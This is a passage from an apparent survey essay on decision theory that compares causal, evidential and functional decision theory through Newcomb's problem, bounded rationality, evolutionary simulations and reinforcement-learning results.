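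They would prefer the program to reason that the copy will reach the same conclusion, so that it can avoid the threat by deciding to refuse. A causal theorist will recognise this as FDT's reasoning and say that they have assumed what they need to prove. But the example does show that a program built to follow CDT would repair itself only in part, fixing its problems with future predictions but not with past ones. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* holds that this hardly matters for people, because nobody has predicted their earlier selves in enough detail.

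### Whether a good theory must recommend itself

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the correct theory to recommend its own use. They say we can praise CDT for revealing its own flaws, but that a theory that recommends abandoning it as soon as possible is a poor candidate for the standard of rational choice. They report that some causal theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, regard the inconsistency over time as rational.

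Self-recommendation can't be enough to make a theory good. An alphabetical decision theory, for example, would recommend always picking the first option in alphabetical order. Its followers would therefore choose it over causal, evidential and functional decision theory.

Meacham calls self-recommendation a nice feature and describes three kinds of agent for whom we shouldn't expect it:

- Someone knows that a coin landed heads but will forget this before she can bet on it. EDT may now favour a strategy of always betting on heads over the strategy of following EDT, only because she will later be choosing with worse information.
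- Someone who values everyone's happiness expects to care only about money one day. She would prefer her later self to go on promoting happiness.
- The alcoholic who would like to visit the bar without drinking expects to give in, so EDT rightly advises her to stay at home.

None of these failures shows a flaw in the theory. Meacham therefore applies the test only to agents who expect to update their credences properly, keep the same utilities and almost certainly stick to the theory. CDT and EDT still fail it in some cases. He takes this as a reason to look for another theory, but allows that CDT or EDT might still be the best available overall.

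A causal theorist can accept that much and still give her earlier answer about character and acts. When she recommends a change on Monday and two-boxing on Friday, she applies the same rule to two acts with different effects. This defence works less well for Eve. She is choosing pieces of apple both when she plans and when she eats, and followers of CDT won't carry out the plan that is best by CDT's own standard.

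FDT's followers cannot be sure of passing every such test either. Yudkowsky and Soares say only that, as far as they know, FDT is stable in this way in fair problems.

### How much the designer should know

An engineer needs to know what problems an agent will face. Schwarz illustrates this with a game he calls Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon fills the opaque box only for people who would two-box in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone should take both boxes in the new game. Doing so gets $1,000 for people who would one-box in the original and $1,001,000 for people who would two-box.

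If the predictions are perfect, a one-boxer gets $999,000 more than a two-boxer each time they meet the original problem and $1,000,000 less each time they meet the Revenge. The engineer should build a one-boxer only if she expects the original to come up at least 1.001 times as often as the Revenge. A reader replied that people constantly decide whether to trust each other by judging character, whereas vengeful demons are rare. That seems right, but it is a claim about the world that the engineer has to supply herself.

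It is harder to say what she should *not* know. In the transparent-box game, she must know the rules but not whether the big box is full. We can't always find this state of knowledge in the player's own past, because she may have learned the rules while she was looking at the boxes. Going back to her childhood doesn't help, because she knew nothing about the game then and probably had many false beliefs that she wouldn't want to be governed by now.

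A case known as counterfactual mugging shows how much can depend on what the designer is assumed to know. A predictor picks a distant digit of pi without knowing what it is. If it is odd, she will ask the player for $1,000. If it is even, she will pay the player $1,000,000, but only if she predicts that the player would have handed over the $1,000 had it been odd. The digit is odd, and she asks for the money. A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500 to a designer who gives even and odd equal credence, but −$1,000 to one who has calculated the digit.

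The digit could never have been even, so the first designer has to work without some mathematics, though she still needs arithmetic to compare the policies. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* criticizes MacAskill's global version of CDT because its followers would miss out here once they had learned the digit. But whether they miss out depends on which designer's viewpoint we take.

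Meacham suggests two more ways of fixing the starting point for his own theory. One is to use the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. The other relies on her present opinions:

CoEU\*(CS) = Σ*ᵢ* cr(ic*ᵢ*) × Σ*ⱼ* ic*ᵢ*(w*ⱼ* : CS) × u(w*ⱼ*)

Here cr and u are her current credences and utilities, and each ic*ᵢ* is a set of initial credences she thinks she may have had. She works out how good the strategy CS looks according to each set and averages the results, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is that she had those credences. This lets her use the theory when she can't remember her initial credences. The averaging doesn't explain why those credences should guide her choices now. Meacham's answer is that the theory gives intuitively better advice in cases like Eve's.

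FDT faces the same difficulty. In Yudkowsky and Soares's equation, an agent has a model of the world and a separate list of observations. She uses the observations only to identify which output of her function she is choosing, not to revise the model. The equation doesn't determine what belongs in each, so someone has to put the rules of the game in the model and the sight of the million in the list.

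### The evidence of one's own deliberation

A considerable advantage of judging acts from the player's viewpoint is that she can use everything she knows, so she doesn't have to decide what to forget. Joyce's 1999 book, which Yudkowsky and Soares quote, also describes the dispute between CDT and EDT as one about viewpoint. He thought the two theories agreed about how to value prospects once an "epistemic perspective" was fixed, but disagreed about which perspective an agent should judge her acts from. Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as offering a third perspective.

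A deliberating agent also has evidence that a designer lacks, because she can notice what she is about to do. Several writers have used this evidence to repair the older theories. Soares and Fallenstein list Huw Price, Jeffrey and Ellery Eells among those who let a follower of EDT reconsider partway through deliberation, after learning what she would otherwise have done. Joyce proposed a similar procedure for CDT in 2012.

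Suppose the man who can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo values his life at $1,000,000, and the journey costs $1,000. Let *q* be his credence that he will stay, which is also his credence that Death will be in Damascus. Under CDT, staying is worth (1 − *q*) × 1,000,000 and fleeing is worth *q* × 1,000,000 − 1,000. He can stop wavering only when the two values are equal, at *q* = 0.5005. On Joyce's proposal, he should settle on that credence and then stay with probability 0.5005 or flee with probability 0.4995.

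So the player's viewpoint isn't fixed either. Her credences move as she deliberates, and she needs a rule like Joyce's for when to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares object that the man will flee about half the time and waste $1,000, because Death can predict that too. He will also turn down the unpredictable $1 coin from Ahmed's variant, because he calculates that he already has about a 50% chance of survival without it, even though he believes Death will be waiting wherever he goes.

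## Standards of right choice and methods for reaching it

The man choosing between Damascus and Aleppo can keep adjusting his credences until they settle because thinking takes him no time or effort. For most people, it takes both. In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, Thorstad (2022) imagines a shopper choosing from a shelf of artisanal vinegars. She could pick a decent bottle at once, but she might need half an hour to find the best one. Suppose the best bottle is worth $2 more to her than a decent one, and half an hour of her time is worth $10. If she works out the expected utility of every bottle, she ends up $8 worse off than if she had picked a decent one at once.

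The economist Frank Knight concluded in 1921 that when deliberating is more trouble than it is worth, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational". We can describe the shopper without this apparent paradox, which also arises in Parfit's cases of rational irrationality, if we distinguish a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. A criterion of rightness specifies what makes a choice right, whether or not anyone can use it as a guide. A decision procedure is a method an agent actually follows to reach a choice. The shopper can accept expected utility as her criterion and still follow the procedure of taking the first decent bottle.

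### A distinction from moral philosophy

The distinction comes from a debate about act-utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if and only if no alternative would do more good. Critics had objected that applying the view leads to practical difficulties and paradoxes. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that they had confused accounts of "right-making characteristics" with decision-making procedures. Act-utilitarianism could be true about what makes acts right even if comparing consequences is a hopeless way of finding the right ones.

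In the Polish version of the paper, *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?* (1973), Bales discusses someone who sees a man drowning. If she stops to compare the benefits of helping and not helping, she has in effect chosen not to help. Bales accepts that she needs a quicker method, but he denies that this refutes the criterion. Someone in a burning building who stops to calculate whether a jump would kill him will die in the fire, yet nobody concludes that Newton's laws are useless. We can use a criterion to know what to look for, and to judge rules of thumb by how often they lead to acts that meet it.

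The distinction doesn't answer every objection about what happens when people follow a theory. Bales discusses the philosopher Richard Brandt's example of a Frenchman in wartime England who is deciding whether to obey a government request to save fuel. He expects nearly everyone else to obey, so he decides that heating his room to 70°F instead of 50°F will do no harm. If everyone reasoned like this, the country would lose the war. Bales thinks this result counts at most against the Frenchman's way of reasoning, because it is false that everyone could turn up the heating without harming the war effort. But each person could truthfully claim that his own heating made no difference. The prisoner's dilemma between twins is similar, because each twin's confession is right by CDT's criterion however well the twins calculate.

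### Theories that advise against their own use

A theory is self-effacing if its criterion of right choice implies that agents should not use it as their decision procedure. CDT is self-effacing the day before a predictor examines a player for Newcomb's problem, because its criterion implies that she should train herself then to take one box.

The shopper's rule saves effort and usually finds a bottle nearly as good as the best, but she wouldn't need it if she could think fast enough. Thinking faster wouldn't help the player, who can already work out easily that two-boxing has better effects. She benefits from her training because the predictor responds to how she will choose. Bales defends rules of thumb as ways of finding right acts, but by CDT's criterion the player's training reliably leads to the wrong act. A causal theorist who recommends the training has to judge procedures by all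 their effects, including their effects on predictors.

Self-effacement is clearly a reason not to use a theory, but it is much less clear that it is a reason to think the theory false. Moral philosophers generally treat it as a weak objection to utilitarianism, because a claim about what makes acts right does not imply that people who think about the claim will act rightly. If a demon punished everyone who consulted a true criterion, the criterion could correctly imply that they shouldn't consult it.

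Avoiding self-effacement also has a drawback. In the transparent-box game, a criterion that never favours an act certain to leave the agent worse off has to favour taking both full boxes. If it also judges procedures by their effects, it will favour training oneself beforehand to leave the box with $1,000. So a criterion that judges procedures by their effects must either be self-effacing here or favour giving up a visible $1,000. Causal theorists accept the first result and defenders of FDT accept the second, and it is hard to show that either is worse without relying on intuition.

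### Deciding how long to deliberate

One way to account for the time and effort of thinking is to include them in the calculation. The statistician L. J. Savage wondered in 1967 whether this would lead to paradox. He noted that under expected utility theory, someone betting on a remote digit of pi ought to compute the digit, even if that would cost more than the prize. Suppose she can bet, not bet, or think about it first. Weighing those three options is also something she can choose to do, so it becomes a fourth option, and weighing all four becomes a fifth. Lin points out in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* that in daily life people stop this regress at some finite point. The problem is to explain why it is rational to stop there.

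The higher levels can be harder than the original decision. *Learning to select computations* (2017) models a person predicting, for example, whether a share price will rise. She earns 1 if she is right and loses 1 if she is wrong. Each step of deliberation has a cost and gives her one piece of evidence for a rise or a fall. If she starts by treating every possible probability of a rise as equally likely, her expected reward before costs is:

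- without deliberating: 0
- after one step, when she thinks one outcome has probability 2/3: 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3
- after two steps: 1/2 if the evidence agrees (probability 2/3) and 0 if it conflicts, which averages 1/3

The second step seems to add nothing, so someone who looks only one step ahead will stop after the first, however little each step reduces her reward. But if the second piece of evidence conflicts with the first, she can take a third step to break the tie, which raises her expected reward from 0 to 1/5. Planning for this adds 1/3 × 1/5 = 1/15 to her expected reward and takes 4/3 of a step on average. She should therefore continue if each step reduces her reward by less than 1/20. Working this out takes more planning than the prediction itself required.

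*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) notes that each new level of reasoning uses additional resources and typically poses a harder problem than the level below. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* gives hardness results for three metareasoning problems, including how to divide thinking time among several tasks.

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, argues that we can nevertheless describe a limited agent as choosing the best option he sees. In one of his examples, the agent can take $100 or a prize that depends on a given 500-digit number. The prize is nothing if the number is prime and $200 if it isn't. He knows the rule but not the answer. He could try to compute it, but he may not know how hard that will be, so he could first buy a book of algorithms, and so on. Lipman looks for a set of options O that leaves none of these possibilities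 out:

O = D(U(O))

Here U(O) is the agent's uncertainty about the options in O, and D gives the options he has for resolving that uncertainty. Lipman proves that such a set exists, although the sequence leading to it may have to continue beyond every finite level. The modeller uses the sequence to find the agent's options. The agent doesn't go through it himself, but takes whichever option seems best to him.

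Thorstad objects that a problem with so many levels no longer resembles the problems people with limited minds face. He prefers to judge acts, deliberation and thinking about deliberation separately, each by its own expected utility. This makes the regress less of a problem, because whether a traveller has booked the right room depends on the rooms, not on whether she first reasoned correctly about how to reason. She needs a good procedure, but she doesn't have to prove it is good before using it.

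### The best program a machine can run

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, avoid the regress by evaluating whole programs. They contrast four standards for an artificial agent:

- A perfectly rational agent always does what has the highest expected utility, with no delay for thinking.
- A calculatively rational agent eventually finds the act that would have been best when it started. A chess program of this kind finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.
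- An agent with metalevel rationality finds the best combination of thinking and acting for each decision, although finding that combination takes time too.
- A bounded-optimal agent runs the program that does best on its particular machine.

To define bounded optimality, let *l* be a program, M a machine and *p*(E) the probability of facing environment E. The value of the program is

V(*l*, M) = Σ *p*(E) × U(the history that results from running *l* on M in E)

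The agent is bounded-optimal if no other program that the machine M can run has a higher value. On an ordinary computer, a chess program that searched every line of play to the end would lose on time. But some program that fits in the computer's memory has the best expected results under tournament rules, so at least one program meets the standard.

Russell and Subramanian work out the best program for some simple cases. Suppose an agent has a fixed set of rules for choosing, where each rule takes time *t* and leads to acts of average value *q*. If every unit of time costs *c*, the best program is the single rule with the highest *q* − *ct*. We can apply this to a traveller who is choosing a hotel while a taxi waits at $1 a minute:

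| Procedure | Average value of the room | Time | Value after paying for the taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first room that meets her minimum standards | $60 | 2 minutes | $58 |
| Compare all the rooms exactly | $80 | 40 minutes | $40 |
| Do both in turn and take the better room | $80 | 42 minutes | $38 |

With the crude rule, she finds rooms worth $20 less on average but ends up $18 better off after paying for the taxi than she would with the exact rule. The exact rule would be better only if the taxi cost less than about 53 cents a minute.

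A crude rule can also be the better choice when delay carries no penalty but a deadline may arrive before a slower rule finishes. In one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. A rule of quality 0.7 that takes seven seconds has a 30% chance of finishing in time, so running it alone is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A rule of quality 0.5 that takes five seconds has a 50% chance, so running it alone is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

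Cognitive scientists apply a closely related standard, called resource rationality, to people. A person is resource-rational if, of the methods her mind can carry out, she uses the one that gives the best results after subtracting the value of the time, attention and mental effort it takes. The traveller's crude rule meets this standard if no other method available to her is worth more than $58.

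Bounded optimality doesn't settle the argument about Newcomb's problem. In Russell and Subramanian's model, what happens next depends only on the environment's present state and the agent's action, so the model can't include a predictor who has read the agent's program. If we add a predictor who reads the program before filling the boxes, the best program to install is one that takes one box, but causal theorists already accept this.

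### CDT as the criterion and FDT as the procedure

These distinctions suggest a compromise in which CDT states what makes an act right, while FDT or another policy-based theory supplies the method for choosing. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly asking which procedure is best. If they are, he finds it odd to present FDT as a rival to CDT and EDT, which are criteria for judging acts. The compromise would explain why a philosopher can recommend two-boxing and still think engineers should build one-boxers.

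But FDT isn't the best procedure by CDT's criterion, since CDT favours retraining oneself only for predictions that haven't been made yet. The compromise therefore fails for predictions already made, where the two theories recommend different procedures as well as different acts.

FDT's defenders would also reject the compromise, because they think the act of one-boxing is itself rational. Yudkowsky and Soares write that Newcomb's problem "doesn't punish rational agents; it punishes two-boxers". A player who takes one box from habit does what FDT recommends, even if she has never heard of decision functions. So FDT can also serve as a criterion of right choice, and its followers may also need a simpler procedure for choosing. Nobody has a general method for working out what depends on a decision function, so FDT's followers might do better with a rule such as keeping promises to people who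 can tell when a promise is insincere.

Someone might defend the compromise by arguing that good procedures make the acts they produce rational. Herbert Simon, who pioneered the study of bounded rationality, called behaviour procedurally rational when it is "the outcome of appropriate deliberation". Gauthier made a similar claim about dispositions. Thorstad rejects this approach using a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. Trusting quick answers may be sensible in general, since checking them all would take too much effort, but someone who bets on 10 cents still makes a mistake.

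Thorstad points out that people often withdraw such answers when someone shows them the error, which is good evidence that a sensible procedure has led to a bad choice. One-boxers, by contrast, already know that the opaque box would have held the same amount if they had taken both, and most would still make the same choice again. A causal theorist can still believe they are mistaken, but she can't cite a change of mind as evidence.

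### The purpose of a criterion that nobody should use

Decision theory is supposed to help people choose, so a criterion they should never use may seem to serve no purpose. McClennen, whom Greene quotes, wanted an account of rationality "as a positive capacity, not a liability". A causal theorist who advises everyone to train themselves out of using CDT seems to treat rationality as a liability.

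She can answer that somebody has to use CDT to find out which training is best. Likewise, we chose the traveller's rule by comparing expected results, even though the traveller never compares them herself. Even if an agent used the criterion only once, on the day she retrained, it would have been useful. She could also use it later to explain why the training was worthwhile and to judge when it would be worth changing again.

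This answer is less convincing if the agent must still believe the criterion after the training. The shopper can easily believe that the best bottle is the right one to buy, because she doesn't know which bottle that is, but the trained player knows which act CDT favours and has to do something else. If believing that two-boxing is right makes her likely to two-box, CDT may imply that she should also stop believing CDT.

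A more extreme predictor might pay only people who have never considered CDT. Anyone who used CDT as a criterion, even just to choose a decision procedure, would miss the payment. CDT could still be true in that world if a criterion states a fact about which acts are rational, but people would have no reason to adopt it if a criterion is a standard they adopt in order to choose well.

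## Evolution, learning and the theories they favour

People inherit some of their way of making decisions and learn the rest from experience, and few pick it after comparing it with others. If agents who decide in one way leave more offspring than their rivals, or collect more reward in training, that way of deciding will spread. This suggests that we could find the best decision theory by seeing which one spreads. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, says he would rather settle the issue of the transparent boxes "empirically than by philosophical argument".

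The argument from selection has a factual premise and a normative one. The factual premise is that, under some kind of competition or training, agents who choose one way replace those who choose differently. The normative premise is that winning such a contest is evidence of rationality, because procedures survive only if they work. Arithmetic or a simulation can establish the factual premise for a particular contest, but someone can accept every such result and still reject the normative premise.

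### When like meets like

In evolutionary game theory, payoffs measure fitness, which is roughly how many offspring an animal has. Each animal inherits a strategy, and a strategy spreads if the animals that play it have more offspring on average than the rest. Skyrms argued in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994) that Jeffrey's formula for expected utility, which EDT uses, is the right way to calculate these averages when strategies are correlated. His *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and “The Logic of Decision”* (2002) gives a short version of the calculation.

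If animals meet at random, every strategy faces the same mix of partners. We can then weight each payoff by how common that kind of partner is in the population. If animals tend to meet their own kind, the mix is different for each strategy, and the weights have to be conditional:

Fitness(B) = Σ pr(A*ᵢ* | B) × Fit(B against A*ᵢ*)

Here pr(A*ᵢ* | B) is the share of B-players' partners who play A*ᵢ*. EDT weights outcomes the same way, but conditions on the act rather than the inherited strategy.

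Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator pays a cost *c* to give its partner a benefit *b*. In an example that Skyrms takes from the biologist W. D. Hamilton, *b* is 2 and *c* is 1:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 1 |
| Defect | 4 | 2 |

Defecting is better by 1 in each column. Now let *r* measure assortment, the tendency of like to meet like:

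*r* = pr(C | C) − pr(C | D)

This is the share of cooperators' partners who cooperate, minus the share of defectors' partners who do. Cooperators receive the benefit more often, which is worth *rb* to them on average, but they also pay *c*. Cooperation therefore spreads when *rb* is greater than *c*, a condition known as Hamilton's rule. If half the population cooperates, the averages are:

| Assortment *r* | Cooperators' partners who cooperate | Defectors' partners who cooperate | Cooperators' fitness | Defectors' fitness |
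|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 2.75 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 3 | 2 |

Without assortment, cooperators are less fit than non-cooperators by the full amount of fitness they give up to help, and they eventually die out. In Hamilton's example, siblings have an *r* of 0.5, at which the two types do equally well. Cooperation spreads when *r* is higher. The cause of the assortment doesn't matter. Cooperators might live near their relatives, recognise one another, or carry a gene that also draws them to the same habitat.

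Skyrms also uses the formula to correct the common shortcut of adding to an animal's payoff a share of its partner's payoff, based on how closely the two are related. Suppose that clones always meet their own kind, and that defecting against a cooperator yields 7 instead of 4. Cooperators get 3 each and defectors get 2, so cooperation spreads. But if we add the partner's full payoff to the animal's own, mutual cooperation scores 6 and defecting against a cooperator scores 8, which wrongly suggests that defectors would prosper among cooperators.

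This example is also a problem for Schwarz's idea of building agents that follow CDT and care about other people. Suppose two clones each care as much about the other's payoff as about their own. Under CDT, each should defect if she is more than two-thirds confident that the other will cooperate, because a total payoff of 8 is better than 6. Since they are clones, they will both defect, for a total of 4. Caring about each other made the twins stay silent in Schwarz's version of the prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't make the clones cooperate here.

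A causal theorist can accept all this arithmetic. Every cooperator in the table would have had one more offspring by defecting against the partner it actually met. The cooperators are in the same position as one-boxers in Newcomb's problem.

### Emotions that other people can see

Parfit's hitchhiker would be safe if the driver could see that she was going to pay. The economist Robert Frank argued in his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason* that emotions evolved partly to solve problems like hers. In one of his examples, a man owns a $200 briefcase. Going to court to recover it would cost him $300 in lost earnings, so a thief who expects him to consider only his material interests can safely steal it. If people know that he would be angry enough to go to court anyway, they will probably leave the briefcase alone.

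Guilt works similarly for promises. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating makes a good business partner, and she profits if others can tell what she is like. Frank thought they often can, because people find it hard to fake the facial expressions and other bodily signs of emotion. But checking people's characters takes effort, and when nearly everyone is honest, few people bother, so cheats do well. He therefore expected honest people and cheats to coexist.

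Frank's account explains why people keep promises that leave them materially worse off, even if they follow CDT. If the hitchhiker would feel so guilty about not paying that she would rather lose $1,000, then CDT advises her to pay. Evolution has changed what she wants but not how she chooses. Topper suggests instead that evolution or culture has built norms such as honour into how people choose, because people's faces partly reveal their plans. Both explanations predict that people will often keep their word to strangers, so the fact that they do is not much evidence for FDT.

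### A simulated contest between FDT and CDT

*An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem* (Albert and Heiner 2001) applies evolutionary game theory to decision theories. In its model, predictors can see which of two types of people they are facing. One type considers its own predictability and takes one box, while the other ignores it and takes both. Evolution favours the one-boxers. Albert and Heiner add a causal analysis to show that this result needs no unusual assumptions about causation. Causal theorists can accept the result, since a person's type exists before the prediction and helps to cause it.

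Topper built a computer simulation in which agents earn payoffs over many rounds. In each generation, 1% of the population reproduces and 1% dies, with high earners more likely to reproduce and low earners more likely to die. Another 0.1% switch to a random type. He left EDT out because of its "problems and unpopularity", so the agents follow FDT, CDT or simpler strategies.

Topper's first game is a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 7 each and two defectors get 4 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. The 10,000 agents start equally divided among three types. Cooperators always cooperate. Defectors always defect, and he uses them to represent CDT. Followers of FDT cooperate only if they think their opponent is likely enough to follow FDT too. Before choosing, each agent sees a signal of the opponent's type that is right 90% of the time. In the first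 generation, the followers of FDT average 6.8, the Defectors 6.1 and the Cooperators 3.1. FDT goes on to take over the population.

The result depends on how well the agents can read each other. When the signal is right 60% of the time or less, FDT also recommends defecting against everyone, so its followers spread no faster than the Defectors. At about 65%, they begin to cooperate with each other and eventually win.

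Topper also started one run with CDT far more common than FDT. FDT still won in the end, and he concludes that CDT is open to invasion while FDT is not. But FDT's followers began cooperating only when the two groups were about equal in size. Until then they earned no more than the Defectors, so higher earnings can't explain their growth up to that point. Random switching probably does, because it turns more Defectors into followers of FDT than the reverse as long as Defectors are more numerous. When Topper turned the switching off, the ratio stayed at about nine to one in CDT's favour.

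In the second game, 3,000 agents, half following FDT and half following CDT, face transparent boxes with prizes of 1,000 and 10,000. The predictor is right 99% of the time. FDT agents average 0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 9,910 a round, and CDT agents average 0.01 × 11,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 1,100, so FDT wins quickly. In six further runs with random prizes and random accuracy, FDT won quickly in three. If the predictor is too unreliable or the prizes are too similar, FDT also recommends taking both boxes, and neither group has an advantage.

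In the third game, each agent tries to guess two-thirds of the average of all guesses, which range from 0 to 100. A third of the players guess at random. In the first round, followers of FDT guess 21.05, which is exactly right, and followers of CDT guess 23.68. The population later settles at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT. But Topper programmed the followers of CDT to ignore each other when estimating the average, a treatment he admits is "perhaps rather shallow". CDT requires an agent to treat other people's guesses as unaffected by hers, but it doesn't stop her from predicting them. If followers of both theories expected each other to guess 20, they would all guess 20 and be right.

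Leaving out EDT matters most in the prisoner's dilemma. In the transparent-box game, EDT followers would take both full boxes and do no better than CDT followers. But in the prisoner's dilemma, an EDT follower who thought she was facing another would see her own cooperation as evidence that her opponent would cooperate, and could earn as much as FDT followers do. If EDT and FDT followers each cooperated only with their own kind, whichever group was larger at the start would have the advantage.

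### Learning from rewards

An agent can also learn how to choose within her own lifetime. She can never observe what she would have got by choosing differently, but she can record what she chose and what followed. Oesterheld (2018) argues that she will come to follow EDT if she does whatever has been followed by high rewards in similar situations, a rule psychologists call the law of effect. As her record grows, the average reward after each act approaches EDT's expected utility for that act, so she learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld calls the proof trivial but notes that the result often surprises people.

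*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) reached a different result for a common kind of learning program. The program estimates the value of each act from past rewards and usually performs the act with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries others. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows only the probability *p* that the program will take one box. The transparent box always holds 5, and the opaque box holds 10 with probability *p* and is otherwise empty.

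If *p* is 0.9, the program averages 9 when it takes one box and 14 when it takes both. If *p* is 0.1, it averages 1 and 6. Taking both averages 5 more whatever *p* is, so the program does it more and more often, and the opaque box is full less and less often. Eventually it takes both boxes every time and earns 5 a round, although it would have earned 10 by always taking one.

Bell and colleagues prove that programs of this kind, if they explore enough, can settle only on ratifiable policies. A policy is ratifiable if each act it leads to is the best one available, given that the agent is following that policy. Two-boxing is the only such policy in their version of Newcomb's problem. A program that stops exploring early enough may stay with one-boxing, because it never collects the data that would make it rate two-boxing higher. Some programs never settle on any policy. In Death in Damascus,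 for example, the only ratifiable policy is to go to each city half the time, and a program can't follow that policy if it nearly always performs the act it currently rates highest.

The two results differ because the learners face different predictors. Oesterheld's player meets a predictor who usually foresees each choice, so her records link one-boxing with full boxes. Bell and colleagues' predictor foresees only the probability of each choice, so on any round the box is just as likely to be full whichever act the program tries. Their program could still learn to take one box if it kept records for whole policies, for example by always taking one box for a month and then always taking both for a month. An agent can therefore learn to one-box or to two-box from the same rewards, depending on whether it records them for single acts or for whole policies.

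Bell and colleagues think such situations are common, and give the example of a self-driving car. A company could test careful driving by letting the car choose each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers wouldn't know which style it was using, so careful driving might seem to prevent many accidents without making journeys much longer. But once other drivers know that these cars are always careful, they may cut the cars off more often, which makes journeys longer and less safe than the test suggested.

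In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested a program that compares whole policies. The program, an infra-Bayesian agent, can treat several models of the world as possible without assigning them probabilities. It scores each policy by its expected reward under the model least favourable to that policy, then picks the highest-scoring one.

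In their Newcomb test, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box may hold $10. If the predictor's accuracy is α and the agent takes one box with probability *p*, its average reward is

10 × [*p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − *p*)

At α = 0.9, always taking one box earns $9 on average, and always taking both earns $2. The averages are equal at α = 0.55, as Lewis's formula for the threshold implies. Over 1,000 episodes, the agent took one box when α was above 0.55 and both when it was below.

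But Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, and they say it had nothing to learn. Its pessimism made no difference either, because it had only one model to consider. It took one box because its designers programmed it to evaluate policies and to include the policy's effect on the prediction. The test confirms that such an agent one-boxes, but it doesn't show that learning leads agents to evaluate policies.

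The agent did have to learn in another experiment, which involved no predictor. It chose repeatedly between two options, one of which paid 1 more often than the other. In risky worlds, the option that paid more often also carried a chance of losing 1,000. Aryal and colleagues measured regret, the amount by which an agent falls short of the best policy for its world:

| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophic loss |
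|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% to be risky | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% to be risky | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% to be risky | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian agent that badly underestimates the danger, but in mostly safe worlds its caution greatly lowers its payoff. If we judged the two methods by which one survived, the result would depend on how many worlds were dangerous and how well the Bayesian agent had estimated that number.

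### From survival to rationality

The normative premise is easier to accept if selection rewards what the agents want. It does in Topper's simulation, where agents reproduce according to the utility they earn. In nature, selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, which may not be what any individual wants. Someone who wants two children and time to paint isn't irrational just because her neighbour, who wants eight, will have more descendants. Skyrms writes that in evolutionary game theory "the real players are the strategies", which persist while individuals come and go. A strategy can therefore do well without serving the aims of the individuals who carry it.

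Training can also reward something other than an agent's success in the world. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) considers agents rewarded by an overseer, who may judge by her own beliefs about the world. Suppose an overseer who accepts CDT scores each choice in Newcomb's problem by what she expects it to cause. She will always score two-boxing higher, and an agent trained on her scores will learn to two-box, however little money it makes. We can then infer from its training which theory the overseer accepts, but not whether she is right to accept it.

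Even if selection rewarded exactly what agents wanted, the winner would still depend on the environment. For example, cooperators die out if *r* is 0 and take over if it is 0.75. Topper, like the reader who answered Schwarz's case of the vengeful demon, thinks that our world favours people whom others can trust. That would be a good reason to want to be such a person, but it doesn't apply to agents whose plans nobody can read.

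Selection also doesn't favour a theory over a habit that leads to the same acts. At the start of Topper's prisoner's dilemma, an agent could match the followers of FDT by cooperating whenever the signal showed that the opponent was of its own type, without working out any expected utilities. If thinking took time or energy, agents with this habit would outcompete the followers of FDT, who would die out even though their theory recommended the same acts.

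A causal theorist can also question whether evolution supports EDT's reasoning, even though Skyrms's formula looks like EDT's. If players of Bluecomb have more children when they win more money, and blue-eyed people happen to inherit a tendency to take one box, one-boxers will at first have more children on average. But eventually a mutation will produce a blue-eyed two-boxer, who gets an extra $1,000 each time, and her descendants will take over. If a predictor could detect the mutation itself, as in Albert and Heiner's model, the mutant would find the opaque box empty and her line would die out. So, given enough mutations, selection favours one-boxing only if being a one-boxer causes the box to be full.

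## Intuitions about imagined cases as evidence

Decision theorists have mostly argued from imagined cases, which is simpler than simulating which agents prosper. They describe a choice, note which option seems rational, and show that a theory recommends a different one. If the intuition is firm enough, they count the case as evidence against the theory. The smoking lesion became famous because philosophers used it this way against EDT.

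Verdicts on imagined cases are intuitions, meaning judgements that people find convincing before they have an argument for them. Most philosophers would not let a single intuition decide which theory is better. They usually aim for what John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, in which they compare their verdicts on cases with their general principles and, where the two conflict, revise whichever they trust less until the two agree.

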